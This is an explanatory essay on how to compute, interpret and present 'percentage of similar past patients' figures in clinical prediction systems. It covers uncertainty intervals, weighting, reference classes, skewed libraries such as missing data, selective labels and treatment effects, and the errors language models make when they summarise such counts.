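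AUROC also depends only on the order of the predictions, so it would be the same whether the neighbour shares equalled the true risks or were all twice as high. A doctor who reads 70% as a probability needs the shares to be *calibrated*, meaning that stated probabilities match observed frequencies.

Krikella and Dubin (2025), in *A Personalized Predictive Model That Jointly Optimizes Discrimination and Calibration*, measured discrimination and calibration while varying the size of the similar group. They fitted a logistic regression to each group instead of counting outcomes. In simulated data, using about 16% of the available patients gave an AUROC of 0.944, compared with 0.861 using all of them. Calibration was good for small groups, worse for medium-sized ones and best when the model used all patients. Small groups had an advantage in this simulation because the true risk depended on combinations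 of features that the regression left out, and fitting it only to similar patients partly compensated for the omission.

Their results for real intensive-care patients gave weaker support for using only similar patients. Using the most similar 20.5% of patients gave an AUROC of 0.772 and an average calibration gap of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 0.789 and 1.2 points using all patients. Another measure of discrimination, better suited to rare outcomes, was slightly better for the smaller group, but the differences on both discrimination measures were within the margin of error.

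Krikella and Dubin also compared equal weights, weights that favoured more similar patients, and weights that deliberately favoured the least similar. The choice of weights made almost no difference, but group size mattered a good deal. This seems to conflict with the simulations by Weerts and colleagues, in which ignoring distance gave the worst results. A likely reason is that Krikella and Dubin's groups were large and their regression could adjust for remaining differences between patients, which a simple count of outcomes can't do.

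### What a bigger library guarantees

Fix and Hodges's condition reduces both errors as the library grows. The number of neighbours, k, must increase without limit so that chance variation averages out, but k as a fraction of the library must shrink towards zero so that the neighbours stay close to the patient. Under fairly general conditions, the neighbour share then approaches the patient's risk, a property called *consistency*.

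If k stays at 20, enlarging the library makes the neighbours more similar to the query case but does not reduce the chance error. With ten million records, the twenty nearest patients might be nearly identical to it, but the interval for 14 of 20 would still be 48% to 85%. *Topics in Random Matrices and Statistical Machine Learning* (2018) notes that, for yes-or-no predictions with a fixed k, the error rate generally settles above the best possible rate, however large the library. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) gives an example where a vote among 100 neighbours makes far fewer mistakes than copying the nearest one, although neither rule is guaranteed to approach the best possible error rate as the library grows.

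For a library of a fixed size, the condition gives almost no guidance on choosing k. The square-root rule satisfies it, but so do rules that give a twentieth or twenty times as many neighbours. With 10,000 records, these three rules set k to 100, 5 and 2,000 respectively.

To say anything about a finite library, researchers have to assume something about how quickly risk changes from one patient to the next. *Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification* (2014) uses a smoothness condition designed for nearest-neighbour methods. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, quotes the standard result for a known level of smoothness. With n records and d features, the best achievable error shrinks roughly in proportion to:

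n^(−β/(2β + d))

Here β describes how smoothly risk changes with the features. A β of 1 means that risk can't change faster than some fixed rate as the features change. In that case, halving the error takes 2^(2 + d) times as many records, which is 16 times as many with two features and 4,096 times as many with ten. If a hospital's search uses ten unrelated features, doubling its records reduces the error by only about 6%.

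Suppose the hospital makes no smoothness assumption and wants intervals that contain patients' true risks 95% of the time, whatever the relationship between features and risk. Barber also proved that if no two patients ever have exactly the same features, such intervals can't keep narrowing as the library grows. In a population where everyone's risk is 70%, Barber's formula gives an average width of at least 92 percentage points. The intervals must be this wide because the same records could have come from a population in which 70% of patients were certain to return and 30% were certain not to, with the two kinds too finely mixed for any neighbour to be informative.

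So the narrow interval for 140 of 200 depends as much on the assumption that similar patients have similar risks as it does on the data. The hospital has to make that assumption however many records it has.

Coarser descriptions of the cases partly solve this problem. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) shows that intervals can be narrow without assuming smoothness when the features take a limited number of combinations, such as age bands and broad diagnoses. The smallest possible width is proportional to M^(1/4)/n^(1/2), where M is roughly the number of combinations and n is the number of records. Four times as many records can halve the width, while sixteen times as many combinations double it. But the interval then describes the average risk of everyone with the same recorded combination, and a doctor who knows more about the patient may have good reason to expect a different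 risk.

### When twenty records count as fewer

Weighting by similarity reduces the amount of evidence in a count. A common measure of what remains is the *effective sample size*:

effective sample size = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)² / (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₖ²)

With equal weights, the effective sample size is k, the number of neighbours. Suppose five neighbours have weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. The weights add up to 2 and their squares to about 1.34, so the effective sample size is 2²/1.34, or about 3. If the nearest neighbour stayed at home and the other four returned, the unweighted share who returned is 80% and the weighted share is 50%. Putting 50% and an effective sample size of 3 into the Wilson formula gives an approximate interval of 12% to 88%, which is too wide to be of much use to the doctor.

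The same calculation applies to the earlier example, in which weighting by 1 divided by distance lowered the share from 70% to 37%. The 14 patients who returned each had a weight of 5 and the six who did not each had a weight of 20, so the 20 neighbours count as about 13 equally weighted ones. The approximate interval around the 37% share is 17% to 63%.

Repeated records of one patient also provide less evidence than records of different patients, because they share the same illness, home and habits. If six of the twenty rows are separate stays by one woman who came back each time, counting her once leaves 9 returns among 15 patients, or 60%, with an interval of 36% to 80%. Keeping all six rows would make the interval too narrow and count her history six times.

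Lee and colleagues treated each admission as a separate patient. The database averaged 1.24 admissions per patient, so repeats probably had a limited effect overall, but a few people with many admissions could still make up most of the similar cases found for patients who resemble them. The problem is worse if a system stores a new record every hour to follow an illness over time. A patient's records at hours 47, 48 and 49 will be nearly identical, so one well-matched patient could fill the whole list.

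A hospital can avoid this by including only the closest match from each past patient. It should also exclude the query patient's own earlier stays from the count and show them separately. Whether this patient came back last time is useful, but it is a different kind of evidence from what happened to other people.

### When the system should decline to answer

A system with a similarity threshold can leave out the percentage when too few past cases meet the threshold. The minimum number of cases depends on how precise the percentage needs to be. At a share of 50%, where the interval is widest, about 20 cases give a margin of 20 percentage points either way, and about 92 cases give a margin of 10.

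The hospital could instead consider the decision the figure will inform. If it offers a home visit to anyone whose risk exceeds 30%, then 14 of 20 is enough, because the whole interval lies above 30%. If it reserves visits for risks above 60%, the same count is not enough, because the interval extends below 60%. In both cases, the hospital should use the effective number of distinct patients, since weighting and repeats can make it far smaller than the number of rows.

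A less abrupt remedy is to move shares based on few cases towards a neutral value. *CascadeFilter* (2026), a system for filtering records by meaning, measures the share of a record's neighbours that received the same prediction, and moves it towards one half when the neighbours are few or distant. One half would be the wrong neutral value for the hospital, where the base rate is about 15%. The hospital could add ten imaginary patients who returned at the base rate, which means adding 1.5 to the returns and 10 to the total. Then 4 of 5 becomes 37%, 14 of 20 becomes 52% and 140 of 200 becomes 67%. Ten is arbitrary, and the hospital would need to find a suitable number from its own records.

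### Zheng's proposal for cohorts

*Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (Zheng, June 2026) proposes building this kind of caution into how hospital models report predictions. A *cohort* here is a group of past patients whose definition clinicians can inspect, such as older people who caught pneumonia outside hospital. For a new patient, the system would retrieve the nearest past patients and identify which cohorts they belong to. It would then report each cohort's size, its outcome rate and how well calibrated the model is within it. If the cohort fell below a coverage threshold, the system would flag the prediction and defer to the clinician.

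Zheng's illustration replaces a bare score of 0.83 with a statement that 78% of 412 past patients in the cohort had the outcome within 48 hours. The clinician could then narrow the cohort, for instance to people with advanced kidney disease, and see the new rate.

A cohort of 412 largely deals with chance, giving an interval of 74% to 82%, but its patients may still be dissimilar. If this patient has a much milder illness than most of the cohort, 78% will be too high, and the narrow interval won't show this. Zheng recognises that an average over very mixed patients can be uninformative, but still describes a set of nearest patients as "a debugging tool" and a named cohort as "clinical evidence". That contrast is too sharp, because a name usefully makes a group easier to inspect and criticise but doesn't make its members more alike.

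Zheng sets out several checks for such a system:

- *Coverage*: every test patient should get a large enough and clinically coherent cohort, or the system should defer.
- *Calibration*: the model's predicted probabilities should match the observed outcome rate within each cohort, including small and mixed ones.
- *Stability*: a trivial change, such as moving the admission date by a day, should not put the patient in a different cohort without a clinical reason.

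Zheng also wants prospective studies of whether the evidence changes clinicians' decisions. The calibration check needs patients who were not in the model's training data. If the model was trained on the same 412 people, its predictions may match their outcome rate only because it was fitted to them.

The proposal offers five hypotheses but no experimental results for them. One is that predictions will be less well calibrated for patients with low coverage. To test it, researchers would group new patients by coverage and compare the calibration error in each group. Zheng would count the hypothesis as refuted if the error were unrelated to coverage or consistently rose with it, and wants the result to hold across a range of similarity thresholds chosen in advance. The groups should be the same size, because the usual measure of calibration error tends to be higher in small samples even when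 the model is equally good.

Zheng's definition of coverage for this test can understate how many similar cases the library holds for a patient on the border between cohorts. The system gives each patient a probability of belonging to each cohort, then measures the similarity of two patients by multiplying their probabilities for each cohort and adding the products. Two identical patients have a similarity of 1 if they clearly belong to one cohort, but only (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.5), or 0.5, if they are split evenly between two. With a threshold of 0.6, an evenly split patient would have no coverage even if the library held a thousand exact copies. A positive result might therefore show only that predictions are worse for patients who are hard to classify.

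### Do distant or mixed neighbours give a useful warning?

The closest existing test of Zheng's hypothesis comes from image recognition. Xiong, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks*, examined 504 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They measured how far each test image was from its ten nearest neighbours in the model's internal representation. They then compared the model's accuracy on images with close neighbours and images with distant ones, matched so that the model was equally confident about both.

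More than 80% of the models showed a statistically significant difference, and 72% did after a correction for the number of tests. Models tended to be more overconfident about the isolated images. Temperature scaling, a standard method that adjusts all of a model's confidence scores together, hardly helped. All 504 models were tested on the same photographs, so the result is weaker evidence about hospital records than one might expect from the number of models, but it still makes Zheng's hypothesis more plausible.

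Xiong and colleagues also show how an overall calibration check can miss the problem. Suppose a model is 70% confident about every case, but is right 90% of the time for cases with close neighbours and 50% of the time for cases with distant ones. If the two groups are equally large, the model is right 70% of the time overall and looks perfectly calibrated, although its confidence is 20 points too low for the first group and 20 points too high for the second. *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance* (2025) derives a limit on this kind of error for models whose probabilities are accurate within each neighbourhood.

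*To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) tested whether neighbours can identify individual predictions that are likely to be wrong. Its trust score is the distance to the nearest case with a different outcome, divided by the distance to the nearest case with the predicted outcome. For a patient predicted to be readmitted, the score is 1.5 if the closest patient who was readmitted is at distance 2 and the closest who wasn't is at distance 3. A low score is a sign that the prediction may be wrong. The full method first discards outlying cases, so that a single stray record can't determine the score.

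On five data sets with relatively few features, the trust score identified correct and incorrect predictions better than the model's own confidence did. Its advantage shrank as the model became more accurate. On image data sets it gave little or no improvement, and Jiang and colleagues describe their result on the hardest of these, which has 100 classes, as essentially negative.

Under its assumptions, the mathematical guarantee for trust scores means that a model with a high score probably agrees with the best possible classifier. But even that classifier can often be wrong when outcomes depend on luck. If patients' true risk of readmission is 55%, the best classifier predicts readmission for all of them and is wrong 45% of the time.

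*Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) found that, on every data set tested, a score combining the neighbourhood with the model's output beat a score based on either alone. That is a reason to show the doctor the model's probability alongside the neighbour share.

Rhodes, Brown and Wilkinson (2025), in *Localized Uncertainty Quantification in Random Forests via Proximities*, tested the effect of declining to answer. A random forest is a model that combines many decision trees, each trained on a random sample of the cases. The trees that weren't trained on a particular case can be used to test the forest on that case. One of the paper's trust scores is the weighted share of nearby cases that the forest classified correctly in this test. In the hospital, the doctor would learn from this score how often the model had been right about similar patients, rather than how often those patients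 returned.

Rhodes and colleagues withheld the predictions with the lowest scores and measured accuracy on the rest, over a range of cut-offs and 72 data sets. On a summary scale where 1 is perfect, the share of neighbours the model had predicted correctly scored 0.932. The gap between the forest's two highest class probabilities, which doesn't use neighbours, scored 0.929. A score that compared closeness to cases of the same class with closeness to cases of other classes did better, at 0.965, but an earlier method of the same kind had already reached 0.964. Neighbours can help a system decide when to withhold a prediction, but counting the model's past mistakes among them worked only slightly better than using the model's own probabilities.

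## Which statements about "cases like this one" are mistaken?

Even with enough cases and a correct count, a doctor can misread "70% of similar patients were readmitted", and a badly designed system can base it on the wrong numbers. The table pairs common errors with accurate wording. In its example, 14 of the 20 nearest patients were readmitted. The model had predicted readmission for 18 of the 20, including all 14, and gives the current patient a 62% risk.

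| Mistaken statement | Accurate statement |
|---|---|
| "70% of similar patients returned," with no comparison | "Of the 20 most similar patients, 14 (70%) returned, compared with 15% of all patients." |
| "The model is 70% confident." | "The model puts this patient's risk at 62%." |
| "The model is right about 70% of such patients." | "The model was right about 16 of the 20 most similar patients (80%)." |
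| "18 of the 20 most similar patients were readmissions." | "The model predicted readmission for 18 of the 20, and 14 returned." |
| "All 20 similar patients returned," after a search of returning patients only | "Of the 20 most similar patients with either outcome, 14 returned." |
| "80% of the closest patients returned," after trying several values of k | "14 of 20 returned. We set the number at 20 before the search." |
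| "This patient has a 70% chance of returning." | "Of the 20 patients closest in age, diagnosis and earlier admissions, 14 returned. Other groupings give other rates." |

### Leaving out the base rate, or using it twice

If 70% of the similar patients returned, that is more than four times the average at a hospital where 15% of all patients return, but about what twenty randomly chosen patients would show at a clinic where 68% do. A missing base rate is easiest to overlook when the model predicts the common outcome. At the hospital, "17 of the 20 most similar patients stayed at home" only matches the base rate of 85%, though it sounds like good support for predicting that this patient will stay at home too.

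Some doctors may make the opposite mistake and lower the 70% because readmission is rare. The neighbour share already reflects that rarity if the library holds the right mix of outcomes, because it is calculated from the outcomes of similar patients. Lowering the figure would be right for a screening test that flags 70% of the patients who will return and wrongly flags 30% of those who won't. With a base rate of 15%, only 29% of the patients it flags would return.

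A 70% readmission rate among this patient's 20 nearest neighbours also doesn't mean that most readmitted patients resemble this one. If 1,500 of the hospital's 10,000 past patients were readmitted, the 14 readmitted neighbours make up less than 1% of them.

### Mixing up the patients' outcomes and the model's predictions

The 62% is the model's own estimate for this patient, while the 70% comes from a search and a count.

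The model's accuracy on these 20 patients is a third number. It was right about the 14 who returned and two of the six who did not, or 16 out of 20. With the same 14 returns, its accuracy could have been anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on what it predicted for each patient.

If some patients' outcomes are not yet known, the system should leave those patients out and state how many it left out, rather than count the model's predictions for them. A model usually gives similar patients similar predictions, so their agreement adds almost no evidence that a prediction is right. Suppose 20 patients each have a 35% risk of readmission, and the model predicts readmission whenever the risk is above 30%. It will predict readmission for all 20, although only about seven will return.

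### Letting outcomes decide which cases appear

A search that accepts only cases with the predicted outcome will always show that 100% of similar cases had that outcome. A system that finds 20 neighbours but displays only the 14 who returned will also show 100%.

Other designs also fix the share of retrieved patients who had the outcome, but at a different value. *Role-Specialized Mixture-of-Agents with Open-Weight LLMs for Clinical Prediction* (Hou, Fang and Wang, 2026) describes a system that retrieves the nearest patient who had the outcome and the nearest who did not. This gives a useful contrast, but half of the retrieved patients will have had the outcome whatever the new patient's risk. The share can estimate risk only if the search ignores outcomes when choosing cases.

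### Choosing k after looking

Suppose that 4 of the nearest 5 neighbours returned (80%), 6 of the nearest 10 (60%) and 14 of the nearest 20 (70%). All three percentages are correct, but someone who sees them before choosing k can report 80% to make the prediction look strong or 60% to make it look weak.

This freedom makes high shares much more common. If every neighbour had a 50% chance of returning, the share among 20 would reach 70% about 6% of the time, but at least one of the three shares would reach 70% about 27% of the time. Most of the increase comes from the smallest group, where at least 4 of 5 neighbours would return 19% of the time.

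The hospital can avoid the problem by fixing k in advance or by always showing all three counts. Adjusting the feature weights or the similarity threshold until the share looks right is the same mistake, but it is harder to detect because there are far more settings to try.

### One patient, many groups

The share of neighbours who returned doesn't give the patient's own probability of returning, even if it was counted honestly with k fixed in advance. Suppose this patient has heart failure, has been admitted four times before and lives with a relative. Suppose also that the return rate is 24% among the hospital's heart-failure patients, 45% among patients with four or more earlier admissions, 9% among patients who live with a relative, and 70% among the 20 nearest neighbours. All four are return rates for "patients like this one", but each is for a different group.

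Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. A reference class is the group of cases in which someone counts a frequency. John Venn pointed out in *The Logic of Chance* (1866) that any individual has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes. Hans Reichenbach, in *The Theory of Probability* (1949), recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. He also saw that good statistics for two classes may not determine the rate among cases that belong to both. Suppose 240 of 1,000 heart-failure patients returned, as did 90 of 200 patients with many earlier admissions, and 50 patients belong to both groups. Any number of those 50, from none to all, could have returned without changing either total. A hospital with full records can count the returns among them, but after adding a few more features it may find only two or three patients who match.

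Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects more than the theory that defines probability as frequency, although many philosophers have treated it as a weakness of that theory alone. Rival theories, including those that define probability as degree of belief, also face it if they are informative enough to guide decisions. Hájek proposes treating every probability as conditional. The patient then has no single probability of returning, only a probability given heart failure, another given four earlier admissions, and so on. These figures don't contradict each other, but Hájek concedes that his proposal doesn't settle which probability to act on, so the doctor still has to choose.

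A hospital that chooses a similarity measure is choosing a reference class. The same patient is compared with people who keep being readmitted if earlier admissions get a large weight, and with people who have someone to look after them if home circumstances do. The computer ranks the past cases with equal precision either way, so the resulting percentage can look like a measurement even though it depends on how the hospital chose the weights.

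### What testing can settle

A practical reply to the philosophers is that some classes predict better than others, and a hospital can test which ones do. It sets aside some past patients, calculates their neighbour shares with each similarity measure, and compares the shares with what happened. Forecasts are often judged by the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a return and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. For a patient who returned, a forecast of 70% scores (1 − 0.70)², or 0.09, and a forecast of 24% scores 0.58. Forecasting 15% for everyone scores 0.1275 on average at this hospital, so a similarity measure that doesn't score lower than that gives no better probabilities than forecasting without a search.

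Testing works well when two measures disagree about many patients. Suppose one gives an average share of 70% for 200 past patients and the other gives 40% for the same 200. Whatever proportion of them returned, at least one measure must be wrong by 15 percentage points or more, and the hospital can see which and correct it.

Disagreements about a single patient are harder to settle. Suppose the hospital's patients fall into four equally large groups with these readmission rates:

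| | Failing kidneys | Healthy kidneys | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 75 | 30% | 12% | 21% |
| 75 or under | 12% | 6% | 9% |
| Average | 21% | 9% | 15% |

A search that matches patients only by age has the same Brier score as one that matches them only by kidney function. But for a patient over 75 with healthy kidneys, the first gives 21% and the second 9%. Matching on both features gives 12%, which is a better answer if the hospital has enough such patients. The hospital could divide that group further by diabetes, home circumstances or anything else on record, but it would run out of patients long before it had used every feature.

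The test result also depends on which patients the hospital sets aside, since the measure that does best overall may do worse for people with heart failure. A hospital can therefore have good reason to prefer one similarity measure in general and still be unable to show that 70% is the right figure for this patient.

### Does agreement with the neighbours support a prediction?

Some researchers measure how often the neighbours' outcomes match the prediction, and treat high agreement as support for it. Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou did this in *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026), which covers malicious circuits added to a chip during design or manufacture. Their model used five structural features to label each gate, a basic component of a circuit, as trojan or benign. For each of 11,392 test gates, they retrieved the five nearest training gates and calculated the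 proportion with the predicted label, giving closer gates more weight. The average was 96.51%, which they took as evidence that the retrieved gates reliably justify the predictions.

Training gates picked at random would have done better. About 99.4% of the training gates were benign, and the model labelled about 99.1% of the test gates benign, so random training gates would match the prediction about 98.5% of the time. This uses the paper's stated cut-off, at which the model flagged 104 gates as trojans. At the more usual cut-off of 0.5, it would flag a little over 500, and random gates would match about 95% of the time. At either cut-off, the average mostly reflects how rare trojans are.

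The 75.28% agreement on trojan gates is more informative. The model caught 50 of the 72 trojans in the test set and missed 22. Randomly chosen gates would have matched its predictions for only about 31% of the 72, so the real neighbours did carry some information. Nearly all of those random matches would be on the missed trojans, where a benign neighbour matches the model's wrong label. High agreement can therefore mean that the model and the neighbours point to the same wrong answer.

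Agreement is also partly circular. How circular it is depends on how the system makes its predictions, which the paper describes in two ways. In the methods section, the five neighbours vote on the label, but in the results section, XGBoost, a model made of many decision trees, chooses the label and the neighbours only illustrate it.

If five equally weighted neighbours vote between two labels, at least 60% of them must agree with the result. Agreement would average 69% even if coin tosses decided every label, and about 99.4% if the paper's real labels were shuffled among the gates. At the hospital, a vote of 14 to 6 gives 70% agreement, which is the same figure as the share of neighbours with the winning label.

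The circularity is weaker with XGBoost, but it remains because the model learned from the same labelled gates and the same five features the search uses. New circuits are a harder test. When the training and test gates came from the same 30 circuits, 48% of the gates the model flagged were trojans. When Whitten and colleagues held out whole families of circuits, only 2.5% of the flagged gates were trojans, and the model found fewer than 5% of the trojans.

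Low agreement could still be a useful warning. Whitten and colleagues suggest that people review predictions with less than 70% agreement. To justify that cut-off, researchers would need to test the model on cases from circuits it was not trained on and show that predictions below the cut-off are wrong more often than those above it.

### When a language model writes the summary

A language model that writes the doctor's summary can introduce all of these errors by itself. It may write "patients like this usually return" on the basis of two retrieved patients, or give a percentage that nobody calculated.

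In Hou and colleagues' system, adding a pair of similar patients moved the predicted probability of readmission by about 28 percentage points. The size of the shift was almost unrelated to how far the language models engaged with the evidence, and Hou and colleagues describe it as noise. Adding the pair raised AUROC by 0.225 on one of two tests of predicting death, but lowered it slightly on both readmission tests.

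I found no measured error rate for language-model summaries of similar patients. The closest figure comes from *COACH meets QUORUM* (Ng, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated a diary app for people who have or have had cancer. GPT-4o, now an old model, described patterns in less than three weeks of each user's entries. Two developers checked 66 of its claims and judged 79% consistent with the data. Most errors were overgeneralisations, where a pattern was weak or had strong counterexamples. The developers sometimes disagreed because of vague words such as "often" and "few", which is a good reason to give the doctor a count instead.

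Overgeneralisation is also common when language models summarise research. Peters and Chin-Yee tested ten models on nearly 5,000 summaries in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025). The conclusions were inaccurate in up to 73% of cases, according to Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*. Scimex's *AI summaries of scientific research oversimplify findings* reports that some models were nearly five times as likely as human writers to overgeneralise, and that asking them to be accurate made the problem worse.

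Newer models still overstate evidence, even when they can recognise that a question is unstudied. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested models on 40 questions from newly accepted papers. GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of them to be unstudied, but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. When Zyskind instead built a fixed answer from the model's judgment and separate checks of the cited papers, the share of answers that said so plainly rose to 95%.

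*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) uses "scope inflation" for applying a medical claim about one group, such as people with diabetes, to all patients. At the hospital, a finding about 20 patients of similar age, diagnosis and history could be wrongly extended to everyone with heart failure. A language model can also misinterpret numbers. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) reports that answers often relied on misleading numbers in the retrieved passages. For instance, if a note records that a patient's heart pumps out 70% of its blood with each beat, the model could report the 70% as a risk of readmission.

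Models can also miscount. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models to count identical items in a string. The median model lost count at about 50 items, and Claude Fable 5 at 317. Most models could therefore count 20 simple items, but patient records are harder because the model has to find each patient's outcome, check that any return came within 30 days and avoid counting the same person twice. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tested models on classifying and counting items across long texts, and even the best models of the time struggled.

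Language models give much more accurate counts when a separate procedure does the counting. Song, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models*, using a procedure that kept a running tally of distinct items and passed the result to the model. On 174 questions, this raised accuracy by 63 percentage points for one model and 56 for another, compared with having the models work out the answer from the full text.

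The hospital should therefore use ordinary code to count the outcomes and fill in a fixed sentence with the number of patients, the features compared and the base rate. The language model can explain medical terms around that sentence, and a second program can reject any percentage in the model's text that doesn't match the calculated ones. This would catch an invented "80%" but not "patients like this usually return", so the wording also needs to be checked against the retrieved cases.

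## What happens when the library of past cases is skewed?

If the library misrepresents the hospital's patients, the percentage can be wrong even when the search compares the right features, finds plenty of close neighbours and counts their outcomes correctly. Some patients may be missing, some records may be incomplete, and some outcomes may reflect treatment that the next patient won't get. Adding cases doesn't help if they reach the library in the same way. In the earlier example of a hospital that kept too few records of patients who stayed at home, 2,000 neighbours would give an interval of 68% to 72%, although the true rate was 28%.

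### When a blank record looks like good health

*Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records* (Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues, 2011) checks a library of past cases against a trustworthy standard, which researchers can rarely do. The standard came from a 1997 study by Fine and colleagues, who worked out death rates for people who caught pneumonia outside hospital. They used the traditional method, in which experts read and interpret each record. They sorted patients by severity, from Class I (patients under 50 with no other illnesses and no abnormal findings on examination) to Class V (the most severe). Hripcsak and colleagues tried to get the same results automatically from the electronic records of New York-Presbyterian Hospital.

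Between 1996 and 1999, the hospital had 49,642 cases with some sign of pneumonia. The search kept the 18,715 that had supporting evidence on an X-ray, at least one matching symptom, and no sign of HIV, recent pneumonia or a recent hospital stay. Death rates roughly followed Fine's, but in every class Fine's figure lay outside the 95% confidence interval. Class I, which should have been the healthiest, had almost twice the death rate of Class II.

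When the researchers read records by hand, they found that many of the patients had never had pneumonia but had other conditions, such as sepsis, cystic fibrosis or a tearing aorta. Many patients in Class I belonged in Class III or higher, and several had been in intensive care. When someone arrived with severe pneumonia and died in the emergency department, staff spent little time writing down symptoms, so the patient looked healthy in the electronic record apart from having died.

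A few such records can distort a low death rate. Suppose five of 1,000 really healthy patients die, a rate of 0.5%. Adding ten emergency deaths with nearly blank records raises the rate to 15 in 1,010, or about 1.5%. A nearest-neighbour search has the same weakness, because a blank record closely matches that of a young patient whose only problem is a cough.

Hripcsak and colleagues then tightened the criteria by requiring a diagnosis code for pneumonia and, for patients admitted to the hospital, a discharge summary. Very short stays didn't need a summary, so requiring one excluded patients who died right after arriving. This left 1,935 cases, about a tenth of the earlier number. Their death rates no longer differed significantly from Fine's, and the rate in Class I was only slightly higher than in Class II.

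The repair is incomplete. With a tenth of the cases, confidence intervals are about three times as wide, which makes a significant difference harder to find. The death rate in Class V was also lower than Fine's, perhaps because the stricter rules had removed some of the most severe cases. Hripcsak and colleagues point out that it would have been difficult to tell whether to trust either set of figures without Fine's results. They recommend reading a sample of records by hand, particularly the extreme cases and those that affect the result most. The readmission hospital could start with patients who looked healthy in their records but came back within days.

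In other libraries, a missing measurement does suggest good health. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) studied 14,199 pneumonia patients. The patients' records contained a zero for any measurement that staff had not taken or had assumed to be normal. Patients with a zero for one kidney test had a lower risk of death, apparently because doctors don't usually order the test for people who look well.

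Zeros like these can ruin a similarity measure. In the same data, 91% of patients had a heart rate recorded as zero, and nobody had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. If a new patient's record gives the true rate, a normal 75, that patient is 50 away on this feature from someone whose heart was racing at 125, but 75 away from everyone whose normal rate was stored as zero. The hospital should store "not measured" as its own category and find out why the measurement is missing, since the patient may have been well or may have died before it could be taken.

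### Outcomes known only for some decisions

A bank learns whether an applicant would repay only if it grants the loan. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) calls this the *selective labels problem*, which also arises in criminal justice. Suppose 18 of an applicant's 20 nearest neighbours repaid. The bank had already judged all 20 safe enough for a loan.

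How much this matters depends on how the bank made its decisions. If the bank used only features recorded in the library, the outcomes of refused applicants are *missing at random*. Accepted applicants are then no safer than refused applicants with the same features, and the neighbour share is sound wherever the library has close neighbours, though it may have none for the kinds of people the bank always refused.

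If staff also used information that the library lacks, the outcomes are *missing not at random*, and the neighbours are safer than their records suggest. For example, staff may refuse people with a court judgment against them even when the scoring model would accept them. Suppose 100 applicants have identical records, but 40 have a court judgment that the record doesn't show. Half of those 40 would default, compared with 10% of the other 60. If the bank refuses the 40, the default rate in its library is 10%, while the true rate for people with this record is 26%.

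In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) simulated a lender that kept retraining a scoring model on the borrowers it had accepted. When the model was tested on accepted borrowers, only 1.4% of the people it selected seemed likely to default. In a representative sample of applicants, about 21% of those it selected defaulted, even though the lender used only recorded features. On one feature, the library had no borrowers in the range where applicants were most common. A search set to return 20 neighbours would still return 20 for an applicant in that gap.

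The simulation assumed harsh conditions, with 70% of all applicants defaulting. Kozodoi and colleagues also had real data from Monedo, an online lender that had approved some loans at random. In that data, ignoring the refused applicants typically made the estimated default rate wrong by 3.6 percentage points. Their method reduced the error to 1.3 points by repeatedly drawing possible outcomes for refused applicants, guided by existing risk scores.

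Filling in outcomes like this is a reasonable way to evaluate a model, but the bank shouldn't include cases with guessed outcomes among the past cases it shows. Bad guesses can also do harm. When Kozodoi and colleagues trained models by ten methods, labelling every refused applicant a defaulter worked worst. Approving some applicants at random gives real outcomes instead, but *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) explains that few lenders do this because they would have to lend to high-risk people they would normally refuse.

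A hospital's own records also have gaps. Suppose ten of the 20 neighbours came back to this hospital and four went to another one. If the system uses only this hospital's records, the screen shows a return rate of 50% instead of 70%. A patient who died at home after a week may also appear as someone who did not return, which looks like a good outcome.

### When treatment makes a dangerous condition look safe

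Caruana and colleagues describe a mid-1990s project to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay out of hospital. One system learned from past patients that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, but asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A later account from AAAS, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that people with asthma may also notice breathing trouble sooner and seek help faster.

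The project's more accurate neural network had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers decided not to use it on patients because they couldn't see what else it had learned. Showing similar cases would not have exposed the problem. A doctor who saw that 19 of the 20 most similar patients with asthma had survived would have found the low-risk prediction more convincing. The count would have been correct, but those patients had been treated in intensive care, and the doctor was deciding whether to send this one home.

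Other conditions show the same pattern as asthma. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) analysed late-1980s pneumonia records from 78 US hospitals. After adjusting for other recorded features, they found that the odds of death were 20% lower for patients with a history of asthma, 18% lower for those with chronic lung disease and more than 30% lower for those with a history of chest pain.

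The same thing could happen with readmission. Suppose nurses visit the hospital's frailest patients at home, which cuts their risk of returning from 70% to 35%. The doctor sees that 7 of the 20 most similar patients returned, decides that the new patient can manage without visits, and so doubles that patient's risk. The share of neighbours who returned is a fair forecast only if the new patient gets the same care as the neighbours.

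The screen should therefore include the treatment, as in "7 of 20 returned, and 18 of the 20 had home visits". *Boosting the interpretability of clinical risk scores with intervention predictions* (2022) similarly proposes showing a risk score together with the treatments it assumes. The doctor can then see what the count depends on, but not what would happen without the visits, because only two of the 20 patients went without them and the nurses may have had good reasons to skip those two.

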